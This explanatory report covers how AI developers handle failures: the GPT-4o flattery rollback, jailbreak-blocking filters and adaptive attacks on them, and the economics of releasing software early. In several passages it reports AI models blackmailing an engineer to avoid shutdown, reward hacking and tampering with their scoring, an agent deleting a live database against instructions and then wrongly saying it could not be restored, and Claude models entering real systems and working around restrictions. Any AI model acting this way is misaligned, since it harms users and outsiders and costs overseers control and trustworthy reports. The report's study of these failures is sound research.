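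The gap varies widely around these averages, though. In Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote on competing answers, it rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. In a collection designed to study diverse values, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. How good a guide approval is therefore depends on the conversation, who is rating, and what they think they are judging. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are probably closer to the Arena votes, because in both cases ordinary users rate answers on the spot by their own standards.

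The public may have hated a model that trial users had liked because compliments become tiresome with repetition, as OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback suggests. Another possibility is that most people still liked the model or did not care, while a minority objected loudly. If one user in a thousand found it intolerable, a trial with 10,000 people would include ten such users, and their thumbs-downs would barely move the average. Among 500 million people there would be half a million, some of whom would post screenshots.

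A test for sycophancy therefore needs a standard that does not depend on whether the user is pleased. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the writer was. On average, the 11 models tested told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. Reddit users can be wrong about morality, but the models' flattery had not influenced their judgments. OpenAI could have run a test like this before the launch.

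### The rollback and what it restored

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

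That repair was fast compared with those after the chatbot failures at Microsoft and Air Canada, but it was less complete than it looked. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a version from late March, known as GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost the gains in mathematics, science and coding that came with GG.

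Users had also given OpenAI an earlier hint. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how common such exchanges were.

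Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported at the time that experts saw no easy fix.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes invite users to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

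OpenAI later began measuring sycophancy. When training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Unlike OpenAI's earlier trial on its customers, these tests measured sycophancy as well as whether people liked the product.

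One objection is that a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to flatter in ways the scorer does not detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises this as a longer-term worry but accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now.

Outside testing supports the claim of improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to play users with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants copied that model's messages into ChatGPT by hand, for 20 turns per conversation, and graded the replies for flattery, escalation, harmful advice and the reinforcement of delusions, weighted by strength. GPT-4o produced three times as much of this harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The researchers also tested both models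 through the programming interface (API), where GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as in the ordinary app. Testing a model this way can therefore give a wrong picture of the product.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, so OpenAI soon made it warmer by adding phrases such as "good question". The company said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. So OpenAI had now tested a change of tone for sycophancy, which it had not done for the GPT-4o update in April.

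OpenAI published less about sycophancy in 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* still announce small changes of style, such as an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a comment that listed sycophancy among that update's improvements but gave no figure. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the default models it introduced in August, covers emotional reliance and mental health but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well still measure it, but readers cannot compare those models with GPT-5. Publishing such figures is feasible, since Anthropic reported in 2026 that its chatbot was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to an extract on Simon Willison's weblog.

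The same August document is the best available evidence on OpenAI's promise to block launches over warning signs even when A/B tests look good. In simulated conversations with difficult users, 90.1% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It said it would investigate why the results differed. The release is hard to reconcile with that promise, but the trials had looked for bad replies, which is much better than looking for approval. The new model also did better than the version OpenAI had been offering in May, which scored 85.2%.

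OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes newer behavioural tests that could block the model even from use within the company. OpenAI introduced them mainly because of the model's ability to hack computer systems, so the GPT-4o episode had little to do with them.

OpenAI took much longer to retire GPT-4o itself. It removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, some from people who had grown attached to it. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Programmers could still use it in their own products.

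### The lawsuits over harm to users

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The dates do not fit the April update well, though people sometimes treat the lawsuits as its consequences. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, weeks before the update, and died by suicide in April. His parents sued in August. The update was in general use for only a few days.

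Hill and Valentino-DeVries link the harm more broadly to the versions of GPT-4o that people used throughout that spring and summer, including GG, which validated users and encouraged them to keep talking. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Cases collected by reporters cannot show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

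After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged a different weakness: its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A sycophancy test that scores one reply at a time could easily miss this degradation.

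## What developers change after a failure, and whether the repair holds

After the flattery episode, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in one night and rolled the model back in about a day, but it took more than three months to release a model trained to flatter less. Other developers' repairs vary just as widely in speed. Quick repairs change something around the model, such as its instructions, while slow ones change the model itself or the company's tests.

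Developers also want a repair to last and, ideally, to fix related faults that nobody has reported. Companies rarely publish measurements of whether repairs do this, so much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

### Editing the instructions

The fastest repair is to add a sentence to the system prompt. It takes effect in the next conversation and has no downside for users unless it makes answers to other questions worse. One sentence can correct a whole class of faults, because "follow the published refund policy" is as easy to write as a correction about one fare. However, the model may not follow the instruction, and small differences in wording matter.

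Some of Anthropic's Claude models got into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. The company now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the test.

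*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar repair against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to give harmful information it was trained to withhold. In one defence, a language model wrote extra text to attach to users' messages, and revised it until the known jailbreaks stopped working. When the researchers had only a few real jailbreaks to learn from, this worked better than retraining a filter. When they added hundreds of artificial examples, the filter improved greatly but the extra text hardly improved.

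### Filtering what goes in or comes out

A filter is a separate program that checks users' messages or the model's answers and blocks some of them, without changing the model itself. A developer can usually retrain a filter much faster than the model, because the filter is smaller. Users are worse off when the filter blocks something harmless.

Peng and colleagues turned to filters because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. Instead of looking for a defence that never fails, they asked how well a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one or a few examples. Their best method works as follows:

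1. The developer notices, after the fact, that a jailbreak has succeeded.
2. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at various harmful requests.
3. The developer trains the filter on the original, the imitations and a collection of harmless messages.
4. The filter checks each new message before the main model receives it.

The researchers tried this with six families of jailbreak and three language models that are now old. After one example from each family, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the rate for altered versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15, so the repair also reached related faults, though much less completely. Without the imitations, about 12% of all these attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used the full number of imitations.

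A simpler defence, which blocked messages containing certain patterns of text, also did well on familiar attacks but lost far more of its effectiveness against altered ones. All five defences tested blocked more harmless messages than before, though the trained filter blocked only slightly more. This result somewhat understates the filter's false alarms, because the filter was trained on messages from the same collection that the researchers used to count them.

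The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, but a real attacker can keep trying until something works. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might design around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later tuned their attacks to each of 12 other published defences. They beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. They did not test Peng's filter, but its 15-fold improvement would probably shrink against an equally determined attacker.

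Even a very good filter of this kind needs at least one successful attack to learn from. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for failures that each do little harm, and think it may not be enough on its own where a single answer could do a lot of harm.

### Limiting use and rolling back

A limit on use removes some of what a system can do, as when Microsoft capped Bing's chats at five turns. The developer can impose one immediately because it requires no retraining. But the limit restricts every user, including the many who would never have encountered the fault.

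A limit can stop faults that the developer does not understand or has not noticed. For example, ending a chat after five turns prevents any fault that would appear only in a longer chat, whatever its cause. But the protection lasts only as long as the limit, and Microsoft began loosening its cap within days.

A rollback also works without a diagnosis. It removes every fault and improvement that came with the new version, but leaves older faults in place, such as the flattery that remained after OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o.

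Developers can roll back training as well as products. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before these habits appeared and changed the training tasks that had encouraged them. Without that change, the model would presumably have learned the same habits again. No user lost anything, because Anthropic caught the problem during training.

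### Training on the fault, or on the reasons against it

When instructions and filters keep failing to stop a fault, the obvious repair is further training, which changes the model itself and can take months. The main question is which examples to train on, and Anthropic has published an unusually direct comparison of different choices.

Anthropic researchers had found in 2025 that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to repair this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three such dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

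The obvious repair was to train the model on dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. The researchers generated tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to act unethically. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

They then changed the answers by generating new ones with extra instructions to the model, such as to be honest and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In the new answers, the model still declined but was more likely to explain the ethical reasons.

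In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. For instance, a user might ask how to reach a reasonable goal by getting around a rule. The model took no action itself, so these conversations looked quite unlike the tests. The table compares the results and gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
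|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, model declines | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, model declines and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The gap between 15% and 3% is good evidence that explanations matter, because the model makes the same choice in both sets of examples. The researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results. The quality of the advice also mattered. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped their usual step of having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

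A low score on these tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model was trained on near-copies of them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran an automated audit, which checks for many kinds of bad behaviour in other situations. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results, but the model trained on advice did better on the audit as well.

Anthropic's commercial models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the new methods. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

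The researchers think the original fault came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which gave the model little guidance for situations where it had to act. It therefore relied on what it had learned from its pre-training text, including stories about AIs that turn against people. Two results support this explanation. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

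This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a whole class of faults at once, but Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models from one company. They also say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't detect. Later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe AI agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person to act for them. A model with a low blackmail score might still do any of these things.

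The same repair may work differently on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models generalised to different values. A developer who copies a rival's successful repair could therefore get a different result.

#### Repairing the training tasks

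Developers can sometimes trace a fault to the model's training. AI companies train models on many automatically scored practice tasks, called training environments. If a task is broken or its scoring is easy to fool, training rewards the model for cheating.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing such environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the checking process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from cheating to faulty set-up, and returned them to use only after repairs. Some bad ones still got through, partly because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automatic warnings.

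To find out how much this matters, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test system, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own scoring. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

So poor scoring of practice tasks can lead to misconduct in very different situations, which suggests that repairing the tasks would have wide benefits. But the experiment measured the harm from adding flawed tasks, and Anthropic hasn't published how much its released models improved when it removed them. The company does not think cheating in training explains all such misconduct.

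### Adding a release test, or withdrawing the product

Adding a release test changes the company's procedure but not the current model, so users may notice only a delay to the next version. Writing a test can take weeks or months because staff have to agree on what counts as a failure and check that the scores match human judgment. OpenAI, for example, published sycophancy scores for a new model less than four months after the flattery episode.

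Such a test is useful because each new round of training can bring an old fault back. It covers related faults only if somebody writes cases for them. Kutasov and colleagues point out that developers can also spoil the test by training on its cases, because the score then improves without much improvement elsewhere, and the company loses a way to notice problems. They prefer to keep some tests very different from anything in training.

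Developers usually withdraw a product only as a last resort, though they can do it quickly. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, whereas GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for more than nine months after the flattery episode. Withdrawal removes all of a product's faults, known and unknown, along with everything people liked about it. It does not prevent faults in the next product, as the remarks about religion by Tay's successor, Zo, showed.

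### Repairs that an AI agent makes itself

Correcting a chatbot normally means improving its next answer. An AI agent may also have left behind changes that somebody has to clean up, such as a copied file or an altered setting. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) introduces a system in which the agent does much of this work as soon as the incident happens.

AIR depends on rules that people write in ordinary language. Each rule names the tool that should trigger a check, describes the incident to look for, and says what to do about it. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated household robot pours coffee onto a television that is switched on. AIR then goes through four steps:

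1. **Detect.** Because the robot has just used its "pour" action, AIR has the underlying language model check whether liquid has landed on an electrical appliance.
2. **Contain.** The robot switches off the television.
3. **Recover.** It cleans up the spill, and AIR ends the original task.
4. **Write a rule.** The language model describes the risky plan in general terms. From then on, AIR compares each new plan with this description and blocks a match before the robot acts.

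Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, the simulated robot, and one that uses websites through a browser. They gave the agents risky tasks from published collections and judged by hand what happened. Adding up their counts for the tasks that did lead to an incident gives these results:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Successfully cleaned up | New rule stopped a repeat |
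|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | all 122 that could be undone | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. But it slowed the robot and browser agents by about 40% on safe tasks because each check takes time.

These success rates are high, but the researchers wrote the detection rules from the test collections' own descriptions of the risks. A company would not have such a list of the mistakes its agents are about to make. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, from descriptions and examples, it detected 85% of the coding incidents and 89% of the browser ones. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that mentioned a metal fork in a microwave but no other metal object. Others required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file.

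The researchers also examined how much the rules written after incidents contribute. They ran the same sample of tasks three times, first without these rules, then with the rules from the first round, and finally with rules updated after the second.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents without rules | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulated robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 |
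| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Incidents fell by roughly 90% as soon as the rules were in place, but the later rounds repeated tasks from the first, which made them a much easier test than new tasks would have been. The code agent ended up with only nine rules after 54 incidents, so one rule must often have covered several similar tasks. Xiao and colleagues found that a different pattern of risk usually needs another rule. A later section discusses how far a developer could get by adding rules forever, which is partly a mathematical question.

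The test collection for the code agent has 25 categories of risk, and Xiao and colleagues judged that incidents in 18 of them could not be undone. For example, once an agent has posted a confidential file online, a new rule can protect only other files.

### When the system has already acted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, even though Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

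Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating the agent's development databases from those that hold customers' live data, and announced work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These limits on use suit the fault better than a sterner instruction would have, because the agent had already ignored a clear one. Separation protects live data from any mistake the agent makes during development, not just the kind it made in Lemkin's case, but it does not help once a user lets the agent work on the live system.

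Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly because the data was Lemkin's own. When an agent affects someone outside the conversation, the developer may hear nothing for months, as happened to Anthropic in 2026.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

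The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in these tests.

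In this case, pre-release tests exposed outsiders to the kind of faults that such testing is supposed to keep away from the public. Anthropic first paused its hacking tests, along with some riskier training, which stayed paused for several weeks or longer. Before resuming, it added a monitor that can block a suspicious action before the model carries it out, end the task and alert a person. It also told outside testers to make sure their exercises can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it.

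Anthropic had been strengthening its security since April and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to this and related work. But the company wrote that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They included Claude exploiting a software flaw on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

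On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a tip form to the Philadelphia police, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It had been inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nobody was in a position to alert Anthropic the way a customer had alerted Air Canada, by sending a screenshot of its chatbot's error.

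Anthropic made its August changes after this tip, so the tip isn't evidence that the changes failed. It does suggest that the underlying fault was wider than hacking tests. Anthropic called most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, and said it was changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Sizov's *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that the company does not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for web search and computer use. Kutasov and colleagues had similarly traced the blackmail to too little training for situations in which the model takes actions.

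While it works on the training, Anthropic has cut off live web access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. OpenAI paused training for a second time in September 2026 because safeguards it added after a first incident proved insufficient, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

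Cutting off web access during tests protects outsiders even from mistakes nobody has thought of yet, which no rule or filter is guaranteed to do. But it also makes the tests less like the work customers give these agents, so Anthropic may now find it harder to discover how Claude behaves on real websites before customers do.

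## Why companies release early and repair later

If a company tests a product for another six months, it will find more faults but earn nothing from the product in that time. Releasing it now brings in revenue, and customers will report some of the faults. Economists studied this trade-off in ordinary software long before chatbots became a business. Their models explain much of what AI companies do and help identify which faults a company has little financial reason to prevent.

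### The fixed cost of a repair

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that decides when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Waiting reduces the number of bugs at release but delays sales. Making one more copy of a program costs almost nothing, and so does repairing one more copy, because engineers write a patch once and send it to everyone. The cost of a repair is therefore roughly fixed, while its value grows with the number of customers.

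Four quantities are enough for a much simplified version of the model:

- *N* is the number of customers.
- *g* is what each customer would pay to have the product earlier.
- *d* is the trouble, in dollars, that each customer has with the early version before the repair arrives.
- *F* is the extra cost of repairing the product after release instead of before.

Early release is more profitable when

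N × (g − d) > F.

As an invented example, suppose a company could launch a chatbot now or test it for six months first. The chatbot will be obsolete in two years either way. Customers will pay $10 for each month of trouble-free use, so the extra six months are worth $60 to each of them. But if the company launches now, they expect $30 of trouble before the repairs arrive, so they will pay $30 less. Repairing the chatbot after release also costs the company an extra $300,000.

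| Customers | Revenue if the company waits | Revenue if it releases now, minus the extra repair cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $900,000 | $750,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 100,000 | $18,000,000 | $20,700,000 |

With more than 10,000 customers, the software company earns more by releasing early. But if a kettle maker had to spend $40 repairing each customer's kettle, releasing early would lose it $10 per customer, whether it had a hundred customers or a million. Arora and colleagues accordingly find that market size affects the quality of software but not of physical goods. When costs are comparable, a software company releases a buggier product than a maker of physical goods would, but invests more in repairs later.

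ChatGPT is an extreme case of a large market, with about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. Even a $50 million repair would have cost 10 cents per user. OpenAI can also make some repairs quickly, as when it changed the system prompt overnight. In a working-paper version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) show that investment in repair and early entry reinforce each other. In the example above, if faster repairs cut the cost of each customer's trouble from $30 to $10, early release would pay off at 6,000 customers instead of 10,000.

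The assumption that repairs have a fixed cost suits chatbots better than AI agents. One round of post-training can correct a chatbot's answers for everyone, but it can't restore a database that an agent has already deleted. Someone has to repair the damage separately in each case, so agents are more like the kettle. This should make companies more cautious about releasing agents, provided they pay for those repairs themselves.

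### Why a monopolist may wait too long

In the 2006 model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, even though people often accuse software companies of releasing products too early.

One explanation is that a company charging everyone the same price can't charge its keenest customers the full value they get from its product. Suppose the average customer in the example gains $80 from the extra six months, but the company can charge only $60. With 8,000 customers, early release would bring the company $240,000 after allowing for the customers' trouble. That is less than the $300,000 repair cost, so the company waits. But the company and its customers together would have gained $400,000 before paying for the repair, which is more than the repair cost.

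When Arora and colleagues add a competitor to their model, the company whose product customers value more always releases it earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but customers can use it sooner and the company invests more in repairing it. So a buggy launch doesn't necessarily mean that the company is bad or that customers get a bad deal.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010) also provides evidence from real repairs, comparing flaws shared by different numbers of software vendors. How long a vendor took to repair a flaw depended partly on how many of its direct rivals shared it and partly on how many vendors in other markets did.

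Companies may still repair flaws too slowly. According to a model by Arora, Telang and Hao (2008), a vendor typically releases a patch for a security flaw later than would be best for society. Outsiders can influence the timing by deciding how long to keep the flaw secret. Publicity can also speed up a repair, as it probably did with Bing's chat mode.

### Customers as testers

Software companies often learn of bugs from automatic reports that customers' computers send when a program fails. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, mention that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010. Microsoft credited such reports with helping it eliminate more than half of all errors in one version of Office. A company's own testers often can't reproduce a fault even with the same input,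 because it depends on something else on the customer's computer.

August and Niculescu assume that the number of new bugs found in a month is proportional to the number still undiscovered:

new bugs found = detection rate × undiscovered bugs.

Before release, the detection rate depends on the company's testers. After release, it is the number of users multiplied by the share who report bugs and by the rate at which each of those users finds them. Suppose a program has 200 undiscovered bugs and the testers find 5% a month, or 10 in the first month. If the program is released and 50,000 users who report bugs together find 20% a month, they will find 40 in the first month.

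But every remaining bug can also annoy every user. In the model, the company loses goodwill at a rate proportional to the number of bugs times the number of users, so it loses much less goodwill over a bug that is found while there are still few users. Because of this tradeoff, August and Niculescu find that better error reporting is sometimes a reason to release later. If users will find the bugs quickly, the company doesn't need to launch as early to benefit from their reports.

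This argument for early release is weaker for many AI faults. A program that crashes can send a report automatically, but a chatbot that invents a refund rule keeps running normally, and a customer who believes the rule has no reason to report it. Some users gave GPT-4o's flattering replies a thumbs-up. For faults like these, adding users may raise the detection rate very little while exposing more people to harm.

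### Software that runs on the vendor's servers

Most people use AI models that run on a company's servers, so a repair reaches all of them at once. By contrast, many customers who install software themselves never apply the patch. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* points out that they also put other users at risk, because a security flaw becomes more dangerous the more computers still have it.

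In the model in Choudhary and Zhang's *Patching the Cloud* (2015), a vendor that hosts its software releases it earlier and with more defects than one whose customers run it, and then repairs a smaller proportion of those defects. It does this even though hosting shifts more of the cost of defects to the vendor, and it still makes a larger profit. Perhaps a vendor that earns more from its service has more to lose by delaying it.

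Even so, they find that the hosting vendor, like the overcautious monopolist, may leave fewer defects than would be efficient for society.

Selling software by subscription might make a vendor more careful. Choudhary (2007) explains in *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service* that customers traditionally paid once for permanent use, with optional payments for upgrades, whereas customers of hosted software subscribe. A subscriber who notices a fault can leave, so the vendor has a continuing reason to repair it. The vendor has less reason to repair a fault that subscribers like, such as flattery, because they are likely to stay.

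Bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, can make earlier release worthwhile. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) finds in its model that slow patching can cancel this advantage, because the company remains exposed after someone has found the flaw. AI can help write patches faster, but the company must still check them and install them safely.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws. In the model, the AI company's best waiting period shortens in steps as the company loses more by delaying, and lengthens when the new system is a bigger advance on the last one. A company under strong competitive pressure could therefore cut its waiting period without any new evidence that the system is safe.

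### Harms that don't affect the price

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, bugs matter to the vendor because they lower the product's value to customers. Harm to anyone else doesn't affect what customers will pay.

In the example, early release gave the average customer an $80 benefit and $30 of trouble, for a net gain of $50. Suppose each early copy also does $60 of damage to people who never bought the product. Society then loses $10 per customer even before the cost of the repair, so early release is a mistake in a market of any size. The damage doesn't change the company's calculation, and with 100,000 customers it would still release early. Harm to outsiders can therefore reverse the result that a monopolist waits too long.

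AI products have harmed outsiders, as with Tay's abusive posts and Claude's intrusions into real computer systems. AI agents will probably make such harm more common, since they act on other people's websites and computers.

Customers may also fail to notice harm to themselves, as the experiment by Cheng and colleagues on flattery suggests. A customer who cannot see a fault won't demand a discount for it. In the model, *d* is the trouble customers expect, and they may expect none from a fault like this.

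### When companies pay for prevention

Markets can encourage safety before any harm occurs. Shavell (2008) explains in an encyclopedia article, *Liability for Accidents*, that if customers know exactly how risky each product is, they pay less for the risky ones. Companies then have the right incentive to make their products safe even if nobody can sue them. But if customers know only how risky chatbots are on average, a company that spends money on a safer one can't charge more for it.

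Investors can react to an AI failure before it harms any customer. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement for Bard, a new chatbot it had not yet opened to the public. In the advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken such a picture in 2004. When the error became widely known on 8 February, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, which cut its market value by about $100 billion.

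The fall is poor evidence of how much a factual error mattered to investors, because Microsoft had presented the new Bing a day earlier and investors were probably worried about losing the search business to Microsoft. But the fall gave every AI company a reason to check its demonstrations, since investors see those first.

Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found a smaller, more systematic effect in a 2007 study of ordinary software. When someone announced a security flaw in a vendor's product, the vendor's shares lost about 0.6% of their value on average, and more if it had no patch ready. Investors' reactions therefore gave vendors some reason to prevent flaws, but also a reason to be prepared to repair them.

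Business customers can often judge quality in advance better than consumers can. An airline choosing a chatbot can test it on a thousand questions about its own policies before signing a contract, whereas a bereaved passenger asks one question. The Air Canada ruling also gives the airline a legal reason to test it first.

Buyers who can't test a product well may be able to judge the supplier's methods instead. August and Niculescu reproduce figures for software organisations that an outside scheme had rated from 1 to 5 for how well they define, measure and control their development. Average defects per thousand lines of code fell from 7.5 at level 1 to 1.05 at level 5. A similar rating for AI suppliers would be valuable, but it would need the same kind of evidence, because an orderly development process does not by itself show that a model will follow, say, an airline's refund policy.

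Insurance can also encourage prevention if the insurer can observe a company's precautions. Shavell shows that the insurer will then charge less when the company takes more precautions, which preserves the company's incentive to be careful. If the insurer can't observe them, it will usually offer only partial cover, and the company will tend to take too little care.

Insurers have responded to AI both by excluding it from policies and by offering cover for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. To sell such a policy, the insurer needs to know how well the tool worked at the start, so the buyer must have it tested before anything goes wrong. It's unclear whether such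 a policy would help with a single wrong answer from a chatbot that otherwise performs as well as it did in the test.

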